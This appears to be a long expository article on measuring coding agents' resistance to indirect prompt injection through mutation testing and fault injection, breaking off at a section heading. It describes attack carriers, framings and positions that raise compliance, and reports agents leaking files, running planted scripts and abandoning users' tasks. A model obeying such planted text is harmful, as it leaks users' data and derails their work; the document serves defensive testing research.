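# Measuring how well AI coding agents resist poisoned context, using mutation testing and fault injection

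## Mutation testing, fault injection and poisoned context

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it has finished a software task. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, such as project documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other people's programs. An attacker who can write to one of these sources can plant material that steers the agent towards the attacker's goal, such as copying a password off the machine. Poisoned context is planted material that the agent reads or runs. When it consists of text addressed to the model, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through material it reads rather than through the user's prompt.

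Measuring how well an agent resists poisoned context means trying many attacks under controlled conditions. Software engineers have had two methods for doing this kind of testing since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they make small deliberate changes to a program to find out how good its tests are. In fault injection, they disturb a running system to see how it responds.

### Mutation testing

A test suite is a collection of tests that each run a program on some input and compare the result with the right answer. A suite can be poor even if every test passes, since it may not include the inputs on which the program goes wrong. Mutation testing measures how good the suite is. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program and runs the suite on the changed copy, called a mutant. The rule that produces the change is called a mutation operator. The suite kills the mutant if at least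 one test fails. Otherwise the mutant survives, which may reveal a kind of mistake that the suite would miss.

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Its suite has two tests, `larger(3, 1)` and `larger(1, 3)`, and both should return 3. Three mutants fare as follows.

| Change | Result of `larger(3, 1)` | Result of `larger(1, 3)` | Outcome |
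| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | 1, test fails | 1, test fails | killed |
| `return b` becomes `return a` | 3, test passes | 1, test fails | killed |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 3, test passes | 3, test passes | survives |

The last mutant behaves differently from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which of them the function returns. No test can kill it. It is an equivalent mutant, and the standard score leaves such mutants out of the count:

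**mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)**

Here the score is 2 / (3 − 1), or 100%. Without the second test it drops to 50%, because `larger(3, 1)` returns before reaching the last line. A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change produces a wrong value inside the program, and that wrong value reaches the output that the test compares.

Leaving the equivalent mutant in the denominator would give a score of 67% and send the programmer looking for a test that cannot exist. How much this matters in practice is not settled. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants that are equivalent. At 39%, a perfect suite would score only 61% if those mutants were counted. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*,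 remove duplicates and mutants that do not compile, but treat equivalent ones as too few to matter, partly because no algorithm can identify them all. They nonetheless point to reports from Google and Meta of using mutation testing successfully.

Real mistakes are often larger than one wrong symbol, so using the mutation score to judge how well tests catch them requires two assumptions. Both go back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write programs that are close to correct. The coupling effect is the observation that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

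Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) define the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect more precisely in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let f be the function the programmer wanted, P the program they wrote, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f. A tester can therefore gain confidence in P by ruling out the alternatives in Φ. P must give the right answer on every test input, and every program in Φ must either compute the same function as P or differ from P on at least one of those inputs. Φ is usually far too large to test in full, so the tester tries only a small subset, the mutants. Given the coupling effect, the tester can expect inputs that distinguish P from the mutants to distinguish it from the rest of Φ as well.

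Budd and colleagues proved that coupling holds for one narrow class of programs, decision tables. A decision table lists rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions", and the proof requires that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. They showed that coupling can fail without that requirement, using a table with four yes-or-no conditions. Eight of the sixteen possible test inputs killed every mutant of that table but failed to distinguish it from a non-equivalent one. Coupling therefore needs to be checked for each kind of program and each kind of change. Researchers also still argue over how closely mutants resemble the faults that programmers make.

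### Fault injection

Wang and colleagues class mutation testing as a fault-injection technique, which is fair, since a mutant is a program with a deliberate fault in it. But engineers use mutation testing to evaluate the tests and then discard the mutant, whereas they use fault injection, in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject, to evaluate the system. They choose a fault and where and when to introduce it, inject it while the system is working, and record what happens. Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016), in *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*, describe deliberately injecting software faults as a way to anticipate worst-case scenarios.

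The vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, which makes it active.

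Suppose an engineer deliberately gives a billing program only half of its price file. The missing half is the fault. If the program never looks up a price from that half, the fault has no effect. If it looks one up and stores a zero, the zero is an error. The program may still recover, for instance by rejecting zero prices and reading the file again. It fails only if it sends out a bill for zero. An engineer who records only whether the bill was right cannot distinguish a program that recovered from one that never looked up a missing price.

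These definitions extend fairly easily to attacks. Avižienis and colleagues write that "a malicious external fault is an attack". An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that enables the harm. They also define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which is close to what a test of a coding agent is meant to measure. For example, a sentence planted in a bug report is an external fault, and it stays dormant if the agent never opens the report. If the agent reads it and adds the attacker's step to its plan, the result is an error, and if a password leaves the machine, the result is a failure. An approval prompt that stops the last command prevents the failure but leaves the error in place.

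### What enters a coding agent's context

The vulnerability comes from how an agent assembles its input. A harness, the software around the model, builds the input, runs the tools the model asks for, and may require approval for risky actions. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, divides the context C at any step into four parts: the rules set by the system and its developers, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and anything returned from the environment. A function Γ turns all four into the model's input, x = Γ(C), a single sequence of tokens, which are the units of text a model processes. The model Π then chooses the next action, u = Π(x). If the action is a tool call and the harness allows it, the harness adds the result to the environment part of C and the cycle repeats.

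Everything the attacker controls sits in that last part of C, and Γ puts it into the same sequence as the user's request. As Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data within that sequence. Ordinary software has a grammar that separates the two, and classical injection attacks exploit mistakes in applying it, but a language model has no such grammar. The harness can mark where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to rank the user's words above a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review of 78 earlier studies, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) judge that such training reduces attacks but doesn't eliminate them.

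A carrier is the place that holds the planted material. Most of the carriers below appear in Maloyan and Namiot's classification. *Trojan Horse* (2026) lists recent experiments with several of them, including one on test logs. The newest carrier is the skill, a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task.

| Carrier | Who can write to it | When it reaches the agent |
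| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction files, which hold a project's standing rules for agents | Anyone whose change the project accepts | Usually at the start of a session |
| READMEs and other documentation | The project's maintainers and contributors | When the agent looks up how the project works |
| Source comments, tests and package manifests | Contributors, and the authors of any outside package | When the agent opens, builds or tests the code |
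| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account | When the agent sorts reports, reviews changes or picks up a task |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | When the harness shows the model which tools it has |
| Tool results, such as web pages and replies from online services | Whoever controls the page or service | After the call |
| Error messages and test logs | The authors of the code that ran, or of the data it read | After a command fails or a test run ends |
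| Skills | The skill's author | A short description from the start, the full text once the agent activates the skill |

The victim depends on the entry in the middle column. Nakibly and Babo observe that maintainers write a README and visitors' agents read it, whereas outsiders write issues and the maintainers' agents read them. An attack in an issue can therefore reach an agent that holds the project's access tokens, and the attacker needs only a free account. Timing also matters. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the short description of every installed skill enters the context before the user has asked for anything, so text planted there affects the agent even if it never uses the skill.

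### Planted instructions and planted code

A carrier can hold two kinds of poison, planted instructions and planted code. The instructions work only if the model follows them, but the code does harm as soon as anything runs it, even if the model has never read it.

Coding agents routinely run code written by other people. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) is a benchmark in which the attacker has altered files in a repository. Its four tasks include installing and building a project, and running its test suite. An agent that does either is following its user's request, but a malicious line in a build script or test file runs along with the rest. Li and colleagues stress that such code runs outside the context and that only its output comes back. If a script steals a credential and then prints an ordinary success message, it looks to the model as though the script worked normally.

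A test of planted instructions has to observe whether the model treats text in a file as an order, while a test of planted code has to observe whether the agent inspects a script before running it and how much the script can reach once it runs. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still fail badly on the second test. Li and colleagues note that a skill confined to an isolated environment can reach far less than one running with the user's full permissions, so the same planted script can do severe damage under one harness and almost none under another.

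Attackers can also combine planted instructions with planted code. A planted instruction can tell the agent to download and run a program, and a planted program can print text that enters the agent's context as a tool result. Benchmarks have not covered the two evenly. For example, four of the 169 cases in LivePI use planted code.

### Why a fixed list of attacks measures little

Planting a dozen known attack strings where the agent will find them and counting how many succeed gives only weak evidence of resistance, even if the count is low. If ten attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. This bound holds only if the ten were drawn at random from everything an attacker might try, which is a generous assumption.

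Attacks are not a random sample, because attackers change what does not work. Maloyan and Namiot's review lists six filters for detecting injected text, all with reported bypass rates below 12%. When other researchers tuned their attacks to each filter, between 78% and 93% got through. These figures are for filters, not whole coding agents, and the review takes them from earlier work without repeating the experiments, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

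A fixed list of real attacks is no better. Nakibly and Babo took 43 attacks they had found in GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. None succeeded against the other four models, which would all have received perfect scores on that list. Public lists also become outdated. Zhao and colleagues report that the public part of ART, a large and mostly private collection of attacks on agents, is a small subset that does not transfer to frontier models.

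Even with a longer list, the total depends heavily on which cases its makers include. LivePI ran its 169 cases on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with five different models, and the share of successful attacks ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. The 15 cases that used group chat messages succeeded every time with every model. They account for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on the model with the lowest rate. That model's rate would fall to about 2% if the group chat cases were removed and rise to about 18% if their number were doubled.

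A tester cannot tell from a failed attack alone why it failed. The agent may have recognised the text as an attack, a filter may have matched one conspicuous word in it, or the agent may never have opened the file. The user's phrasing of the task may also have mattered. *Beyond the Payload* sorts real users' requests into 15 styles and finds that vulnerability varies with the style. To separate these explanations, a tester has to change one property of the attack or its setting at a time and run the agent again.

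## Mutating the context and mutating the agent

In a test of poisoned context, the tester can make controlled changes to either the attack or the agent. To vary the attack, the tester starts from a seed, an original attack with a fixed malicious goal, and uses operators to change one defined property of it at a time, such as its carrier or its wording. Each result is a context variant. The agent stays the same, and its resistance score is the share of valid variants it withstands.

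To vary the agent, the tester keeps the attacks fixed and makes copies of the agent, called agent mutants, that each have one deliberate weakness, such as a missing approval step. The attack set detects a mutant if any attack that failed against the intact agent succeeds against the mutant. The set's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects, leaving out equivalent ones. This score measures the attacks rather than the agent, and a developer can use it to judge whether the set would reveal a lost defence.

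Mutating the agent is mutation testing in the classical sense, where a tool changes the program to judge the tests. Here the agent is the program and the attacks are the tests, so a successful attack counts in favour of the attack set. Mutating the context changes the attacks to judge the agent, and a successful attack then counts against the agent. This is closer to fault injection, with the planted material as the external fault.

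### Mutant exploits in 2004

Security researchers varied attacks automatically long before coding agents existed. *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits* (Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti, 2004) tested intrusion detection systems this way. These systems watch network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a signature, which is a stored description of a known attack. A signature written for one version of an attack may miss another version that does the same damage. Commercial vendors rarely publish their signatures, so an outsider cannot find such gaps by reading them.

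Vigna and colleagues took ten public exploits, programs that each take advantage of a specific security hole, and turned each into a template. Their mutation operators rewrote a template at the level of the network packets, the application protocol or the exploit's own content. A stored random number determined every change, so the researchers could regenerate any mutant exactly. They launched the mutants at vulnerable servers on an isolated network while two leading products, the open-source Snort 2.1.2 and the commercial RealSecure 7.0, monitored the traffic.

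Rewriting an exploit may break it, and a detector that doesn't flag a broken exploit has made no mistake. Each exploit therefore came with an oracle, a check on whether the attack had succeeded. Typically the exploit sent back a short message from the compromised server or created a file there, and the oracle looked for that message or file. The researchers excluded all failed attacks from the evaluation. They regarded this as the main difference from ordinary fault injection, which can give a program input that is merely invalid.

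Both products detected all ten original exploits, but working mutants of six exploits evaded Snort and working mutants of nine evaded RealSecure. The operators could produce between about a hundred and several hundred thousand mutants per exploit, and testing stopped at the first one that evaded the detector, so the results show that gaps existed but not what share of the mutants each product would have caught. Vigna and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the two products. They also didn't count false alarms, so a detector that raised an alert on all traffic would have had a perfect result.

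Most of the rewriting techniques were already well known. The testing group NSS had manually tried many of them on similar versions of the same two products and judged both quite resistant to evasion. Vigna and colleagues attribute the difference in results to automation, since a program can work through combinations that nobody would try by hand. Their program searched blindly, however. Kruegel, Balzarotti and colleagues later steered the search by observing the detector as it ran, in *Improving Signature Testing Through Dynamic Data Flow Analysis* (2007).

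Vigna and colleagues use the word "mutant" in their title but explain that their work was not mutation testing, because they never modified the detector. They argue that the comparison fails even with the detector as the test suite and the exploit as the program, because classical mutation operators introduce faults, whereas theirs had to keep the exploit working.

The design carries over to coding agents with one complication. In 2004 the server showed whether the attack worked, and the detector independently showed whether the attack was detected. Testers can also check planted code independently of the agent, by running the script alone in an isolated environment. But a planted instruction has no effect until a model follows it, so the agent acts as both the server and the detector. If nothing happens, the agent may have resisted an effective attack, or the attack may not have been capable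 of working.

### One table, two scores

The results in the following table are invented for illustration. The agent has three defences: a rule in its prompt that warns against following instructions found in files, an approval step before risky commands, and labels that mark tool output as outside material. Each mutant lacks one of them. For simplicity, each attack either always succeeds or always fails against a given copy of the agent.

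| Agent | Variants that succeed | Variants withstood | Does the set detect the weakness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 1 | 5 of 6 | (baseline) |
| Warning rule removed | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 | Yes, through variants 2 and 3 |
| Approval step removed | 1, 4 | 4 of 6 | Yes, through variant 4 |
| Labels on tool output removed | 1 | 5 of 6 | No |

The intact agent's resistance score is 5/6, or 83%. The one failure, variant 1, matters more to the developer than the score because it is an attack that works today and needs fixing. The mutants show which defences stop three of the other attacks. Variants 2 and 3 succeed only without the warning rule, and variant 4 only without the approval step. If a later release accidentally drops either defence, running the set again will reveal it.

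The set's mutation score is 2/3, or 67%, because it fails to detect the missing labels. Perhaps none of the six variants is an attack that only the labels would stop, in which case the developer should write more attacks that arrive through tool output. Or perhaps the labels add no protection, because the model ignores them or another defence stops the same attacks. To check for overlap, the developer can remove the labels and the warning rule together. If variant 5 then succeeds, either defence alone had been enough to stop it.

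If the set had contained only variants 5 and 6, the intact agent and all three mutants would have scored 100%, so the developer could have deleted any one of the defences without lowering the score. A high resistance score therefore means little if the set misses weaknesses. Adding harder attacks does not automatically help. Variant 1 cannot distinguish an intact agent from a weakened one because it beats every copy of the agent. To detect a lost defence, the set needs attacks that beat the weakened agent but not the intact one.

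A high mutation score has a limit of its own, since it covers only the weaknesses that someone thought to create.

### Ways to weaken an agent

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the fullest list of operators for changing an agent, with twelve operators in four classes. It presents an open-source framework for regression testing, which checks whether a change has made an agent worse. The paper represents an agent as A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, T the set of tools, μ the model and ω the orchestration logic, which controls how the agent moves from step to step. An operator m changes exactly one component to produce a mutant A′ = m(A).

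| Class | Operators | Use for testing an attack set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; insert irrelevant text; delete an instruction | Deleting an instruction can remove a warning rule |
| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list of tools; put misleading information into a tool's description | Removing a tool weakens the agent only if the tool served as a check; otherwise it may deprive the attacker of something useful |
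| Model | Swap in another model of similar ability; swap in an older or weaker version | A different model may follow planted instructions more readily |
| Context | Cut the input short; add irrelevant documents; reorder the parts of the input | Little, because these operators change what the agent reads |

Bhardwaj's operators, which are not the ones in the right-hand column, imitate the changes that happen to any agent in use, such as prompt edits and model upgrades. Many of these changes leave the agent's defences intact. Bhardwaj points out, for instance, that a synonym in the prompt should make no difference to a well-designed agent. Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks showed that swapping the model can matter a great deal. But a swap changes so much at once that a tester who sees more attacks succeed will not know which defence was lost.

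The list also lacks the operators that attack testing needs most, because none of the twelve changes ω, which corresponds roughly to the harness. Approval steps and labels on tool output belong to the harness, so two of the three mutants in the illustration would need new operators.

Since a harness is ordinary code, classical tools can fill part of the gap. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to ten widely used open-source agents, mutating only the harness code that reads the model's reply, checks it and carries out the requested action. Tests written by the agents' own developers killed an average of 33.6% of the mutants. Among the coding agents, the score was 24% for SWE-agent, 35% for Aider, 42% for OpenHands, 61% for Roo Code and 71% for Kimi Code. The true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the paper divides by all generated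 mutants, including any equivalent ones. The study also did not look specifically for lost defences. Still, if a harness update broke an approval check, the developers of several of these agents could not count on their existing tests to catch it.

### Deciding a kill when the agent is random

Real agents behave differently from run to run. By luck alone, an attack might succeed in one of 20 runs against the intact agent and three of 20 against an identical copy. A tester therefore has to decide how large a difference counts as a kill.

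Researchers who mutate neural networks met this problem earlier, because training the same network twice gives different results. *DeepMetis* (2021) credits Jahangirova and Tonella with statistical killing, which compares groups of trained networks instead of single ones. DeepCrime, a tool that uses this method, trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with different trained copies and found that the outcome could still depend on which copies were compared. In one case, the test misclassified unmutated networks as mutants 6% of the time.

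Bhardwaj bases the decision for agents on a three-valued verdict. The tester runs the agent n times on a scenario, computes the share of acceptable runs, and puts a 95% confidence interval around it using Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With θ = 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets "inconclusive", because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The same 90% success rate over 200 runs is just enough for a pass.

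A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of three conditions holds on at least one scenario:

1. The original and the mutant receive different verdicts.
2. Their success rates differ by at least a minimum amount δ, and the difference is statistically significant.
3. Some other feature of their behaviour, such as which tools they call, has a significantly different distribution.

If the first condition is taken literally, a single run can change the verdict. With θ = 85%, an agent that succeeds in 180 of 200 runs passes, but 179 successes are inconclusive, so two identical agents could receive different verdicts.

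The third condition is too broad for judging attacks. A mutant that reads more files than the original would count as killed even if no additional attack succeeded. The condition also produces false kills when there are many scenarios. At a 5% significance level, testing one feature on each of 20 independent scenarios would kill an unchanged copy of the agent up to 64% of the time. Bhardwaj corrects for multiple comparisons when combining verdicts across a suite, but not in the definition of a kill.

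That leaves the second condition as the best match for an attack set, provided that only a rise in successful attacks counts, but it requires many runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in 1 of 20 runs against the intact agent and 6 of 20 against the mutant. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The mutant therefore survives at the usual 5% level, even though the attack's observed success rate rose from 5% to 30%. Killing the mutant would take seven successes in its 20 runs.

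Testing q mutants on k scenarios, with n runs of each, takes q × k × n runs, so 20 mutants, 50 attacks and 20 runs of each require 20,000 runs. Bhardwaj proposes using only the most effective operators and stopping each comparison as soon as the evidence is clear. Using 30% of the operators and half the runs of each would reduce the total number of runs by 85%.

Equivalent mutants need a rule too. Bhardwaj presumes a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference, and acknowledges that this can inflate the score. In the illustration, the mutant without labels would show no difference on any of the six variants. Excluding it would raise the attack set's mutation score from 2/3 to 2/2 because the set had failed to detect it.

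AgentAssay provides definitions here, but no evidence yet that they work. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models but reports no mutation scores, and the success rate in the main comparison stayed at 100%. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. The trials included no attackers, and Bhardwaj notes that nobody has confirmed at scale that the coupling effect holds for changes to agents.

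### How well existing tests detect a weakened agent

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied ten systems in which several agents, each with its own permitted and forbidden tools, pass a request among themselves. In one airline system, an agent that answers common questions must not call the tool that changes seats. They used fourteen mutation operators to alter the systems' specifications, for example by removing a handoff between agents or permitting a forbidden tool. The experiment covered 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs, all with gpt-4.1-mini.

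They used three definitions of a kill. The structural definition counts any change in which tools the agents call, which calls the system blocks and which handoffs take place. The outcome definition is based on the order of the steps and whether the agent completes the task. The safety definition requires the mutant to succeed in making a tool call that the original specification forbids. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as dead if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. With only three runs, this rule would kill an unchanged copy of an agent on about one test in ten if the agent takes its usual path 80% of the time.

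Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared three suites that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and a set of ordinary tasks. The best, the quick checks, killed 72% of the mutants by the structural definition but only 56% by the safety definition, by which the other two killed 40% and 50%. These percentages are relative to a reference suite that has a test for every agent, permission, restriction and handoff. That scheme comes from the same researchers' *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026). The reference suite always scores 100%, because a mutant is counted only if that suite can kill it.

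Taken together, the three suites did worst on mutants that deleted a restriction, killing between 19% and 28% of them by the outcome definition. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that losing a restriction breaks nothing and that agents seldom use their new freedom. In their set-up, though, the tool remains unavailable after the deletion. The operator that makes the forbidden tool usable is a better guide to how well the suites detect a lost restriction, and they killed between 49% and 62% of its mutants. The explanation fits these mutants well, because the question-answering agent can now change seats but only sometimes does, and a customer who asks about baggage gives it no reason to. Only a test that deliberately pushes the agent towards the forbidden tool will reliably reveal the change.

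Poisoned context is such a push, so an attack set should do better than ordinary tasks at this, but only for defences that its attacks reach. A tester also has to look at the attacks one by one. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) introduced seven defects into an airline's customer-service agent. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate over the whole suite fell by more than ten percentage points and a 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. A hand-written suite of 50 tasks detected none of the seven by that rule, and a suite of 90 tasks generated by a language model detected one.

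One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Three hand-written tasks that needed the tool had passed before the change and failed after it, but the suite's total rose from 25 passes to 27 because other tasks happened to go better. Even if the other results had stayed the same, losing three tasks out of 50 would have lowered the pass rate by only six points, too little for the rule to catch the defect. The study is a small pilot with one run per task, and when Yadav repeated the relevant tasks with the original agent, two of the three earlier passes did not recur.

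The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If only three of 50 variants depend on the approval step, removing it can raise the overall attack success rate by at most six percentage points, even if all three go from never succeeding to always succeeding. Comparing the intact agent with the mutant on each variant separately would make that change obvious.

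## Operators that generate variants of an attack

An operator must not change a seed's malicious goal or its verdict, the rule that decides whether a run reached that goal. Otherwise, if the success rate rises, a tester cannot tell whether the variant is more persuasive or asks for something easier.

Changing only the goal of an attack can greatly affect how often it succeeds. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) put 314 malicious requests into the same template and planted them in rule files for the coding editor Cursor. On average, requests to explore the system succeeded 91% of the time, and requests to send data out succeeded 56% of the time. The method of reaching a goal matters too. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted requests in README files for an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 to leak a private file. The agent complied in six of seven runs when asked to copy the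 file to a remote server, but in only one of seven when asked to email it. It is therefore better to treat the email version as a new seed, even though the same file leaks.

### Six families of operators

| Family | What changes | What else has to stay fixed | What a difference in outcome would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | The choice of words and the sentence structure | The request, the reason given for it and the tone | The model or a filter reacts to particular phrases |
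| Character-level change | How the words are spelled or encoded | The words themselves | A filter matches exact text, or the model cannot read the altered text |
| Framing and claimed authority | The reason given for the request, and who seems to be making it | The request and its place in the carrier | The model gives weight to claims it cannot check |
| Position within the carrier | Where in the file or message the text stands | The text and the rest of the carrier | The agent reads only part of the carrier, or the surrounding text affects how the model treats the request |
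| Choice of carrier | Which file, message or tool result holds the text | The text, and the chance that the agent reads it | The agent trusts some sources more than others |
| Link to the user's task | How relevant the text claims to be to the user's request | The malicious request and the user's task | The agent follows text that looks useful for its work |

Rewording an attack can change more than the tester intends. Kao and colleagues tried four phrasings and found that direct commands worked best, while polite suggestions led to more refusals. In the logs, the agent skipped instructions that looked optional. The polite wording had made the instruction look optional, so its lower success rate doesn't show that the agent found it more suspicious.

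A character-level change can raise or lower an attack's success rate. If the rate rises, a filter was probably matching the exact text. If it falls, the model may have been unable to read the altered version, and the drop would not be evidence of resistance. The tester can check whether the model can read such changes by altering a harmless sentence in the same way and asking the model what it means.

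Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, framed the same malicious request in four ways for each of 20 office tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, carried out 5 of the 20 when the request was a plain note, 11 when it promised to benefit the user, 12 when it was an official order, and 15 when it gave the agent a new role. Rashidi compared each framing only with the official order and found no significant difference. But framing did affect this model, because the widest gap, 5 against 15, has a p-value of about 0.004 by Fisher's exact test and remains significant after correction for all six possible pairs.

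A framing that strengthens an attack on one model can weaken it on another. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text, on 510 cases from an older benchmark. Jev chose the attacker's action in nine cases when the request was plain, and in none when the request claimed priority over all earlier instructions. That claim had strengthened the same attacks against some language-model agents.

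Changing the carrier also changes the chance that the agent reads the planted text at all. When Rashidi moved the text from the first tool result to the second, successes fell from 12 of 20 to 4 of 20, but 13 of the 20 agents in the second case finished their task without calling the second tool. Among the agents that received the text, 12 of 18 followed it in the first result and 4 of 7 in the second, so there is little sign that they trusted one result more than the other.

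Wu and Lim tested whether linking the planted text to the user's task affects the attack by adding a sentence that introduced the text as related material. To control for the added length, they also ran a version with a neutral sentence in its place. Claiming a direct relation raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.003 over this control, less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

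How closely a malicious request relates to the user's task is separate from any link stated in the planted text. For example, a request to send files somewhere fits naturally into a task about sharing files, even if the text states no link. To vary the actual relationship while keeping the malicious goal fixed, the tester has to change the user's task and run a new baseline without the planted text.

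### Single changes and combinations

The effect of operator *a* is p(a) − p(s), where p(s) is the success rate of the seed and p(a) is the rate after applying the operator. Because the two attacks differ in one property, any difference too large to be chance must come from that property. If a variant differs from the seed in both its framing and its position, the tester can learn whether it works better but can't tell which change was responsible.

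When comparing ways to vary an attack, it is easy to change two things at once without noticing. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, with attacks planted in pop-up windows. Varying the window's position, size and colour while keeping the message fixed moved the success rate within a range of 6 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. New messages raised it from 16% to 68% and from 24% to 61%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the message matters far more than the appearance. However, an automatic search used feedback from failed attempts to improve the messages but not the appearance, so some of the gap may be due to the search.

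Testing one change at a time can miss effects that appear only when two operators are combined. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted an instruction to run a script in the READMEs of ten repositories. They varied the instruction's position and whether a wrapper made it resemble a system message. The agent was the open-source OpenCode, running the model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent ran the script, out of those in which it opened the README.

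| | Beginning of the README | End of the README |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 8% | 2% |
| Resembling a system message | 6% | 20% |

With plain text at the beginning as the seed, moving the text to the end lowers the rate by six points and adding the wrapper lowers it by two. If the effects simply added up, the combination would score 0%. It scores 20%. The difference between the actual and the predicted rate is the interaction of the two operators:

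**interaction = p(ab) − p(a) − p(b) + p(s) = 20 − 2 − 6 + 8 = 20 points**

A tester who tried each change only on its own would have discarded both operators and missed the most successful of the four attacks. Day and colleagues suggest that the model treats plain text late in a README as ordinary documentation, but that the wrapper makes late text look like a new system message.

The interaction may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of position. Kao and colleagues found that position made little difference in READMEs. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested text planted in research papers that a model was reviewing, and found that it worked much better at the bottom of the paper than anywhere else. Position probably has no fixed effect that a tester could apply to a new attack.

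A harmless instruction is a useful control here. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varies the position of a harmless instruction, the size and number of configuration files, and whether a contradictory instruction is present. If an agent overlooks harmless instructions at some position, its failure to follow a malicious one there is not evidence of resistance.

Because testing every combination quickly becomes expensive, it makes sense to start with single changes and add the combinations that a coverage criterion requires.

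### VATS and the error message

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) applied seven operators to one carrier, the error message that a tool returns when it fails. They suspected that agents implicitly treat error messages as authoritative, because an agent has to act on them to recover from failures. A model played a developer's assistant with five tools. The attacker controlled the code-search tool, which returned an error containing a planted instruction meant to make the model email the attacker a list of the user's files.

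| Operator | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Error type | Expired login, compliance block, rate limit |
| Framing | Command, step towards recovery, official policy, report of something already done |
| Authority markers | None, moderate, high |
| Position of the instruction | Start, middle or end of the message |
| Specificity | Generic or technical names |
| Urgency | Low, medium, high |
| Rephrasing | New wording from a language model |

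Patel and Pai first changed one property of the seed at a time. They then kept the three most successful variants of each generation and changed those again. They ran this process separately for each of four models, which produced 39 or 40 variants per model. They scored each response on whether the model took the attacker's action, whether it failed to flag the instruction as suspicious, and whether it abandoned the user's task.

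| Model | Took the attacker's action | Did not flag the instruction | Abandoned the user's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | .67 (26 of 39) | .97 | .67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | .65 (26 of 40) | .97 | .88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .28 (11 of 40) | .55 | .42 |
| GPT-5.5 | .23 (9 of 39) | .49 | .13 |

A model's results can differ across the three measures. Of the cases in which GPT-5.5 carried out the instruction, it flagged the instruction in 44%, so a warning does not mean that the model stopped. Qwen3-Coder abandoned the user's task in 88% of cases, more often than it carried out the instruction, which means an attack that steals nothing can still prevent the agent from doing its work.

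In the first generation, putting the instruction in the middle of the error message was the only change that got all four models to comply. Patel and Pai conclude that position is the main factor in compliance, ahead of claimed authority and urgency.

### How much the VATS figures can support

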